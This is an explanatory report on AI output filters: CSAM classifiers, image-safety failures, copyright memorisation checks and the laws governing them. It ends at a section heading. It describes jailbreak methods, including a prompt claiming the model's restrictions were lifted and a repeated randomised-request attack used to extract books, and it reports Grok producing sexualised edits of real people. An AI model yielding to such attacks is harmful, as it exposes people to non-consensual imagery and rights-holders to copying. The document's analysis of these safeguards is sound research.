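It is simple to write a rule against sexual images of children, because nobody's consent can make them acceptable, but the images are hard to detect. One reason is that possessing them is a crime in most places, so developers can't freely collect examples to train and test filters on.

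Comparing hashes with a database of known child sexual abuse material can't catch newly generated images, so classifiers have to detect those. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes how the company uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on uploaded content.

In November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for child sexual abuse material, free to vetted organisations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting hub, helped to train and evaluate it. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers would therefore have fewer innocent family photographs to examine. At fal, a company that tested the classifier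 early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

The average hides a serious gap between racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The share it missed was therefore two and a half to four times as large for images tagged as showing Black people. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause, but also credit it for publishing the figures. Other developers of these classifiers publish no comparable evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better.

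### A request that named nothing forbidden

In early May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming, examined a prompt that people were sharing to get odd, funny pictures from ChatGPT. With a word or two changed, the prompt produced violent and sexual images. The BBC, which reported the finding in June, saw pictures of a man with a large head injury, a dead young woman covered in blood, and a frightened woman tied up and gagged. Others showed nudity and sexual posing. The people were AI-generated adults, and the prompt had not specified any of these subjects.

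Mindgard acknowledges in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that the request also told the model its restrictions were gone. The company's founder, Peter Garraghan, was therefore a little generous when he called the request "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction" to the BBC.

This type of failure comes from open-ended requests, where the harm first appears in the output. The prompt contains no forbidden subject for a filter to find, so the system relies mostly on checking the picture. As a rough estimate from OpenAI's figures for instant mode, the share of forbidden pictures getting through would rise from 3.9% to 12.7% if the prompt check caught nothing.

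Mindgard says it alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. After the BBC made contact, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers replied that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. In July, Mindgard reported that a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour, and guessed that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's tendency to produce such pictures. Outsiders can't confirm that guess, and the BBC understood that OpenAI was still adding measures to discourage these pictures. Mindgard also gave no success rate, and it sells the kind of testing it recommends. Still, the pictures show that several layers of protection failed, and a fix for one wording often doesn't block similar ones.

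The request also worked on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tested the request for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because an attack that usually fails can still work after enough tries.

Grok's pictures looked more like stylised horror films and magazine shoots, while ChatGPT's resembled real crime-scene photographs. Mindgard attributes the difference to training data. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different pictures.

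### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok had failed in a much simpler way a few months earlier, around the beginning of January 2026, when people on X could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to show that person in revealing clothing or a sexual pose. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. The person in the photograph had no part in the exchange and might learn of it only after others had seen the picture.

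On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make abusive pictures, but subscribers still could. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to stop users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

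Reuters then had reporters submit clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot. Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, but the chatbot produced them for 45 of the first 55 prompts and for 29 of 43 in a later round. Reuters couldn't determine whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. With samples this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

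Grok produced pictures even when the reporters' prompts stated that the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical prompt, so the technology to block these requests already existed. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled those requests.

### Why consent is hard to filter

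A filter can block a request when the user admits that the person pictured hasn't agreed, but most abusers have no reason to mention it. Suppose a woman and her former partner each upload the same beach photograph of her and ask, in the same words, for a lingerie picture. She wants it for a modelling portfolio, and the former partner wants to humiliate her. The filter receives the same image and text in both cases, so it has to treat the requests alike.

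Even a better classifier can't tell the two cases apart, because the fact that separates them isn't in the image. The same problem arises with planted instructions that match a genuine note.

Violence poses a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's rules allow sensitive material in scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, so the same image of a wound might be acceptable in a medical lesson but not as entertainment. The problem is milder because the conversation often gives some clue to the purpose, while it rarely contains evidence of consent from a person who isn't there.

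Models also have difficulty recognising that someone is real. A model may recognise a famous politician because its training data contained many pictures of them, but it has no such record of a private person. An uploaded photograph is a strong clue that the person is real, but a user can also start with a picture of an invented adult that passes every check, then add a real person's face in a later edit, turning the picture into abuse of that person. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT could be made to put both fictitious and real people into sexualised positions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June the researchers showed the BBC a new image made with a different method.

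A provider can refuse all requests for sexualised edits of real people, as Grok's rivals did in the Reuters test. This protects people who haven't agreed to be depicted, but it also blocks some requests where the person has consented. Refusing still seems right, because a victim may be unable to get a picture removed from the internet, whereas a refused user only goes without one. The EU has since banned apps made to produce such edits.

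A service can instead collect consent separately from the image. At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of images showing photorealistic people and blocked all video uploads, according to its *Sora 2 system card*. People could still create a "character" from their own likeness. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, they could see every video that used their character, including other people's drafts, and delete or report any of them. They could also set stricter limits, for instance on changes to their appearance or on embarrassing situations.

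Under these controls, agreeing to appear in a friend's joke doesn't mean agreeing to appear in any video. But a person can delete a video only after someone has made it, and deleting it from Sora doesn't remove copies that others have saved.

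## How do copyright checks work, and what do they miss?

A filter can often detect copying, because the provider can compare the output with the original work, but it can't determine from a photograph whether the person shown consented. Copyright checks range from searching for exact strings of text to scoring how similar two works are. Providers need these checks because generative models store parts of the works they train on.

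### How a model comes to hold a book

Memorisation means that a model's weights contain a piece of training data in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that piece. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes both from market substitution, the legal question of whether a copy could replace a purchase of the original.

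Training raises the probability a model gives to whichever token came next in the training text. When the same passage appears many times, as quotations from a popular novel do, these probabilities can approach 100%. If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it reproduces the whole passage about 60% of the time. If it gives each token 50%, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. Researchers therefore treat a long exact match as strong evidence of memorisation. According to Cooper, the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

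A model can raise copyright problems without reproducing a work exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work even when nobody can extract the work word for word.

### From trained refusal to fingerprints

The simplest check is to train the model to refuse to recite protected text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how chat training affects memorized text in Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which is available both before and after that training. By the paper's measure, the model reproduced up to 92% of a test book before chat training, including one passage of 2,680 words. Chat training reduced the figure to between 10.5% and 24.5%. Further training on Haruki Murakami's novels raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%, although the test books were by other authors. The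 measure overstates reproduction, for reasons given below, but the changes are large enough to show that chat training mostly hid the text rather than deleting it.

#### Looking up known text

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has a separate check that doesn't rely on the model to avoid copying. Users can choose to block suggestions that match public code. The filter compares a suggestion and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters, with public code on GitHub, and Copilot withholds the suggestion if there is a match or near match. Users who leave blocking off can see which repositories contain the matching code and under which licences, then decide whether to use it.

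Searching every public repository for each suggestion would take too long, so a service of this kind needs an index. In a typical design, the service cuts known code into overlapping windows, hashes each one and stores the hashes for quick lookup. A 400-character function contains 251 windows of 150 characters. If one variable name appears at least once in each window, renaming that variable changes all 251 hashes, so an exact lookup finds nothing even though the program does the same thing.

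Allowing near matches helps catch altered copies, but the provider then has to decide how similar the code must be to count as a match. Programmers everywhere open a file or sort a list in much the same way, so a loose rule would block code that nobody owns. The check also can't find work that isn't in its index, such as code from a private repository.

Google's Gemini has a similar check for prose. When it is triggered, the user gets an empty reply with a notice that the model was reciting. Liu and colleagues encountered it with *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and other novels, and concluded that Google must keep copies of these books for comparison, though stored hashes could also work.

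#### Recognising sounds, pictures and names

Exact hashes can't match a song or picture that has been saved in another format, because the file's data changes. Fingerprints record features that survive the change. One common audio method identifies which frequencies are loud at each moment, keeps the strongest peaks and stores the distances between them. Background noise adds peaks but leaves most of the original ones in place.

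A simple way to fingerprint an image is to shrink it to a small grid and record whether each square is brighter than the next, which might give 64 ones and zeros. A resized film still might differ from the original in three of the 64 places, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. A service could treat any picture with fewer than ten differences as a copy.

Fingerprinting methods find copies of a particular recording or picture. If a music generator reproduces a protected melody in a new voice and at a new speed, the peaks in the audio signal move, so the fingerprint may not match. A picture of Darth Vader in a new scene matches any film still about as poorly as a picture of a stranger does. Detecting the character requires a classifier that recognises him, like those that image services use for nudity or gore.

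A simpler check uses a list of blocked names. The service refuses prompts that contain "Darth Vader", or removes the name before passing the prompt to the image generator. But the user can describe a tall man in a black helmet and cape, and a model trained on thousands of pictures of the character may still draw him. Name lists also block innocent requests, such as one for a birthday card for a daughter who happens to share the name Elsa with the princess in *Frozen*.

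Output checks also don't cover everything an AI agent can do with other people's work. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents choose copyrighted works even when public-domain works are available. If an agent puts someone's photograph into a slide deck, a filter on generated images never checks it, because the agent didn't generate the photograph.

### How a small edit gets past an exact match

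Suppose a protected story contains this sentence, invented for the purpose:

> The lighthouse keeper counted the ships each evening, and each evening there was one fewer, until the harbour held only his own small boat and the sound of the bell.

A chatbot produces this:

> The lighthouse keeper counted the vessels each evening, and each evening there was one fewer, until the harbour held only his own little boat and the sound of the bell.

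Three of the 30 words are different. The longest unchanged run is eight words, so a rule that blocks runs of ten or more would allow the sentence, and would also allow a whole novel altered at this rate.

A filter that blocks every exact match with the training data can still let through memorised text in slightly altered form. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022) by building such a filter and testing models with it. Small changes to the prompt, such as asking for a different style, were enough to get round the filter, and in some cases the original prompt worked unchanged. A filter that works word by word can also cause the alteration itself. When it blocks the word that would complete a match, the model uses its next most likely word and then continues with the memorised text.

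Similarity scores are meant to catch such copies. One simple score is the share of the original's five-word sequences that also appear in the output. The lighthouse sentence has 26 of these sequences and 11 remain after the edit, so its score is 42%. A filter that blocks anything above 30% would catch the copy that the ten-word rule missed.

The filter would also block a book review that quoted the sentence in full, but pass a retelling that kept the keeper, the vanishing ships and the bell but used new wording throughout. Changing the threshold won't fix this, because the score measures shared wording, which doesn't by itself determine whether a text infringes copyright.

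### What the law compares

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar in their original elements. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the Supreme Court's example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Neither poet has infringed, even though the poems would score 100% on any similarity measure.

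The legal test of similarity is loose. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) cites the version that federal courts in California apply, which depends on whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works similar in "total concept and feel". A distinctive character can be protected separately, so a new story about Darth Vader may infringe without repeating a line of dialogue.

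Copyright doesn't protect facts, ideas, methods or stock phrases, so an output can match them exactly without infringing. In Cohen's example, a cookbook's text and pictures may be protected, but the way of cooking a dish is not. Microsoft's text check looks for known recipes, so it could block a plain list of ingredients and quantities that anyone may repeat. Reproducing protected text can also be lawful in a review, a parody or a news report, depending on the purpose and the amount used.

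*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same mismatch under EU law. Courts have to judge similarity in the parts of a work that copyright protects, while automated checks mostly measure shared wording or related meaning. A provider can still sensibly use such a check to screen outputs, but whether it flags an output doesn't settle whether anyone has infringed.

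### Extracting books from products on sale

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these protections by trying to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States.

In the first phase, the researchers gave each model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. They moved on to the next phase only if the reply contained at least 60% of the rest of the opening in one unbroken run. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so for those two the researchers used a known jailbreak that sends randomly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000, until one works.

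In the second phase, they kept asking the model for more text until it refused, reached the end or used up the budget. They supplied no further text from the book.

They then measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that came out in long and almost word-for-word stretches:

1. Find every run of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any shorter than 20 words.
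3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discard any shorter than 100.
4. Add up the matching words and divide by the length of the book.

A 60-word match and a 50-word match separated by three changed words count as 110 words. Two 40-word matches with the same gap are not counted because they total only 80 words, below the 100-word minimum. The measure therefore includes passages with light edits, like those in the lighthouse sentence, but excludes short matches that could be chance.

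These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest stretch | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

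*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. In most pairings of model and book, the model produced 10% or less of the book, and no model produced any of one book. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and two public-domain books, and at least 32% of three other books. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. As expected, every model failed the first phase.

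The table isn't a ranking, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as they could, and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is also a poor guide to how much it has memorised. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1's refusals were better than the other models', which counts in OpenAI's favour, but the model still contained the text.

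The products' output filters did little to stop the copying. Gemini's recitation check interrupted early runs until the researchers changed their settings, and they often made hundreds of requests for more text without triggering a filter, which suggests the filters checked each reply separately. The researchers acknowledge that there are easier ways to get *Harry Potter* than spending $120 on a jailbroken chatbot, but extracting it for $2.44 without a jailbreak is much cheaper and easier.

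Much of the remaining output repeated the books' characters, plots and themes in new words. Near-verbatim recall does not measure this kind of overlap, though a court might count it as infringement.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app. No comparable test of models released in 2026 seems to have appeared, so outsiders can't tell whether current products still reproduce books this easily.

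#### Does five words count as copying?

Liu and colleagues reported that, after extra training on how to expand plot summaries into prose, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not included in that training. They generated 100 answers for each excerpt and counted a word of the book as reproduced if it was part of a run of at least five words that also appeared in any of the answers.

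Cooper, who also worked on the Ahmed study, argues that this measure is invalid. Five words in a row can match by chance, especially when a model gets 100 tries at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could rebuild a short phrase from names and events it had just read. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave scores between 20% and 51%, although no answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

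The covered words don't form a readable book, either. They come from scattered pieces of different answers, and a reader would need the original to put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o output alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 a book.

A version of the paper that breaks down the matches by length partly supports both sides. In the main tests, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. The average is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. But for GPT-4o and *Coraline*, the longer matches covered 68.9% of the book, which chance can't explain. Liu and colleagues also added controls that compare the books with unrelated text, and these gave much lower scores. They still haven't run the test Cooper considers most important, which is to repeat the whole procedure with books published after the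 models were trained.

Cooper published the critique because people involved in or considering lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure as evidence.

### A mathematical guarantee

All the checks so far look for copying after it has happened. Vyas and colleagues proposed a way to build models that are unlikely to copy in the first place, called near access-freeness. It borrows the legal idea of access. For each protected work C, imagine a "safe" model that trained without it. Any resemblance between that model's output and C would be an accident, as with the two poets. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every possible output y:

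p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

Here p is the real model's probability of producing y, and safe_C is the safe model's. The number k, measured in bits, limits how far the real model can favour any output. Adding up the outputs that are substantially similar to C gives:

chance of copying C ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model copies C by accident

Suppose a protected passage has 50 tokens, and a model that has never seen it has a one-in-eight chance of guessing each token correctly. Its chance of producing the whole passage by accident is 2⁻¹⁵⁰. If k is 100, the real model's chance is at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than one in a quadrillion. If k is 150 or more, the formula guarantees nothing.

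To build such a model, the developer splits the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each. A combined model gives every output the lower of the two probabilities, then scales them up to add to 100%. In this example, only the first model has seen the protected work:

| Output | First model | Second model | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
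| Protected work | 60% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
| Original text A | 30% | 70% | 30% | 75% |
| Original text B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 25% |

The lower probabilities add up to 40%, so scaling them to total 100% multiplies each by 2.5. k is therefore the base-2 logarithm of 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. The first model would recite the work more than half the time, but the combined model would do so about once in 400,000 attempts.

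Cohen groups the objections into technical, legal and practical ones. On the technical side, the guarantee covers only one prompt at a time. If each prompt can reveal ten bits about a work, 15 prompts could in principle reveal all 150 bits of the passage above. Cohen also proves that, with a training method designed to fail, the construction can reproduce a work in full from a prompt containing only the work's unprotected ideas. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But a model can satisfy the definition and still copy verbatim, despite what the name suggests.

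The strongest legal objection, which Cohen takes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, is that copying a protected work infringes even if the copier could have got the same text elsewhere. For example, a safe model trained without the official edition of a novel might still have learned the text from a pirated copy.

In practice, popular books are copied and quoted so widely online that some of their text will end up in both halves of the data. If both models in the table gave the protected work 60%, taking the lower figure would still give 60%. To prevent this, developers would have to find every copy and derivative of every protected work, which is unrealistic for the data behind a large chatbot. They would also have to pay to train and run more than one model.

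Cohen proposes protecting the careful user instead. The guarantee covers anyone who would be very unlikely to copy a work if they used a model that had no access to it or anything derived from it. That person must also be unlikely to copy the work when using the real model. Someone who pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it gets no protection, which seems fair. Cohen shows that differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example, can provide this guarantee. But it too requires training data without duplicates, so the practical objection remains.

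### How courts and regulators treat the filters

How much a good filter helps a company in court depends partly on whether a work memorised in the model's weights legally counts as a copy. If it does, the company may be infringing even if the filter blocks all of the memorised text from the output.

#### Germany

The Munich Regional Court took that view in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, the German music-rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary, the court found that both the text memorised in the model and the text it produces can infringe copyright. Simple prompts had been enough to get the lyrics, so OpenAI couldn't attribute the output to a jailbreak. OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026, and no ruling seems to have been reported since.

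The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose service generates songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, holding them in the model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and producing the outputs. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly but recognisably. They applied American fair-use law to the training and rejected Suno's defence. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages and may no longer produce close imitations of the six songs in the case without permission.

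England's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. It held that the model doesn't store the pictures it trained on. Liu and colleagues argue that different evidence about memorisation might have changed that result. If so, a company could train a model lawfully in one country and still infringe by offering it in another.

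#### The United States

American judges have so far given filters more weight. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta could train on books under fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In both cases, the authors lacked evidence that the models reproduced their books in any substantial way. The judge in Anthropic's case noted that the company had placed software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them. (He did not excuse its use of pirated copies, and the company settled.)

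The US Copyright Office took a similar position in a May 2025 report. One factor in fair use is how much of a work the defendant copied, and the Office thinks copying an entire work for training may count less heavily against a developer with effective safeguards on output. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, point out that this makes the defence depend on security, because a use that was fair might stop being fair if a new attack defeats the filter. The *Harry Potter* results are the kind of evidence that was missing in 2025, though a court might give less weight to text that took 5,000 jailbreak attempts to extract than to text the model produced on request.

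*Concord v. Anthropic*, a case publishers brought over the lyrics of 499 songs, directly addresses outputs. An agreement the court approved in January 2025 requires Anthropic to keep its existing lyric guardrails and apply them to new models. Both sides have since asked Judge Eumi Lee to decide central issues without a trial. Anthropic argues that training is a transformative use that the court should judge separately from outputs, that the publishers lack evidence of market harm, and that users cause any lyrics Claude produces (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). The publishers reply that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the songs (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

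At a hearing in October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She doesn't seem to have ruled by early December. In early November, a California federal judge dismissed claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). That ruling appears to come from a separate lawsuit and doesn't decide the 499-song case.

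In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of programmers' claims that GitHub's AI model illegally removed copyright notices from their code. Anthropic now relies on that ruling in its defense against a similar claim from the music publishers.

#### Film characters

Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios object to new pictures of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, so word matching is irrelevant. In their complaint, Disney and Universal argue that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity and could block their characters in the same way. According to Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, the company argues that fair use allows it to train on such images.

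The cases have been joined and are still at the stage of exchanging evidence. Under an order of 29 September, Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers access to the images and videos behind versions 4 to 8 of its models (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). Midjourney has also tried to narrow the claims by citing a Supreme Court ruling from March that limits when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Anthropic's argument about users raises much the same question of whether the copy is made by the person who types the request or the company whose model answers it.

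#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for filters directly. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The copyright chapter has five measures. A company that signs must:

- adopt a copyright policy
- collect only material it can lawfully access when it crawls the web
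- respect machine-readable signals that reserve rights
- reduce the risk of infringing outputs
- provide a contact for complaints

The measure on outputs requires the company to forbid infringing uses in its terms and to use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to stop its model from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so xAI must show another way that it meets the Act's copyright duties.

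The code doesn't specify how long a match must be before a filter should block it, or how much of a book a tester may extract before the safeguards count as inadequate. A rule that blocked any ten-word match would be easy to write and audit, but it would let the altered lighthouse sentence through. A rule that used the code's own words would cover that sentence, but developers would first have to turn "in an infringing way" into a test the filter could apply.

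## What do laws demand of the filters, and can a legal rule be written as one?

Most laws on generative AI give companies the same problem as the EU's copyright code. They define duties with words such as "adequate" or "consent", but a product needs a rule that software can follow. A product team can block a category of output everywhere or only in the countries that forbid it, check ages, label what the model makes, remove something by a deadline, or keep records for a regulator. The main laws call for different combinations of these measures.

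| Law | Applies since | What the company has to provide | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Technical records; for the most powerful models, also adversarial tests and incident reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, marking of AI output | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on sale | A machine-readable mark | €15 million or 3% |
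| EU AI Act, nudification ban | 2 December 2026 | Safeguards against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | €35 million or 7% |
| US Take It Down Act, platform duties | 19 May 2026 | A way to request removal, and removal within 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Notices and a self-harm protocol; yearly reports from July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
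| UK Online Safety Act | In stages from 2025 | Risk assessments, measures against illegal content, age checks | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| China's standard GB/T 45654 | 1 November 2025 | Keyword library, test questions, set refusal rates | None in the standard itself |

Where a row gives two figures, the higher one applies.

### Europe: records, marks and a ban

The amended AI Act, as published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. These companies must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report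 serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties is a requirement to block specific requests with a filter.

The transparency rules are easier to implement in software. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes must carry a label, and AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. A generator can add the mark to everything it produces without judging the content, but the mark does not prevent it from producing harmful content such as fake nudes.

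The nudification ban comes closest to regulating filters directly. According to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, explains that it applies to two kinds of system:

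- systems intended to make such material
- systems for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome, and which lack reasonable and adequate safeguards

The second kind is the one relevant to a general image service. The preamble's examples of safeguards include most measures that image services already use, such as cleaned training data, refusal training, prompt guardrails, classifiers and abuse detection. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden output, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways.

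The preamble doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. In OpenAI's own tests, one of its Images 2.5 models showed a forbidden picture for about 0.5% of sexual requests, and nobody can tell from the legal text whether a rate like that is low enough. The legal standard also changes over time, so if a competitor halves its failures, a filter that was adequate last year may no longer be.

The ban is narrower than its name suggests. It does not apply to cartoonish pictures or to realistic ones in which the intimate parts are covered, so it would not cover many of the underwear and bikini edits that Grok made in January. A filter that matched the ban exactly would allow those edits, though other laws may still apply.

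Developers can't freely hold abuse images to test their filters. The preamble could help because it allows red-teaming and evaluation where national law recognizes the tester's right to do this work, so the protection depends on the country.

The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission is also asking Google, Apple and Meta how these apps reach users through their platforms. These inquiries may achieve more than any filter against apps built for nudification, because an app store can remove a product that advertises undressing people without examining any pictures.

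### The United States: complaints, protocols and investigations

The Take It Down Act applies after publication. People who post intimate images without consent can face criminal penalties, and platforms must remove the images and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the platform duties. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that these duties cover services that provide a forum for user-generated content. An image generator that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it doesn't obviously fit that description, so the duty to remove images falls mostly on the sites where people post them. The FTC has nevertheless warned 12 websites that their nudification tools may violate the law, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply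 with Take It Down Act*.

Under this design, the platform doesn't have to work out from a picture whether the woman in it agreed, which image filters can't do, because she supplies that information in her request. Software can then track the 48-hour deadline and search for copies. But someone can file a false request against a lawful picture. Two days leave little time to investigate, and the platform can be fined for leaving a picture up but not for taking a lawful one down, so a cautious platform will remove lawful pictures too. The duty to find "identical" copies also helps victims less than it might, since anyone can crop a picture before reposting it.

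California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). Someone harmed by a violation can sue (California Legislature, *California SB 243*, 2025). The law sets no success rate for the protocol, which matters because trained safeguards can weaken over the long conversations people tend to have with companions.

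The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. A timer can do this perfectly, but identifying the minors is harder, and the law firm ZwillGen points out that the statute doesn't explain when an operator "knows" a user's age. Suppose an age-prediction model gives each user in a group a 70% chance of being under 18. If the operator treats that as knowledge, the three in ten who are adults get the children's version, and otherwise the seven in ten who are children miss the protection.

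The Federal Trade Commission can also act without a law written for chatbots. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit children's use of them. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, notes that such orders support broad studies rather than a particular case. The agency went further in 2026, when it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to an October CBS News report. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards.

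The agency's general power covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it can hold a company to its own promises. If a company advertises that its chatbot won't discuss a subject with children, and the chatbot does, regulators can argue that the advertisement was deceptive even though no law required the filter.

### Britain: the same model inside and outside the law

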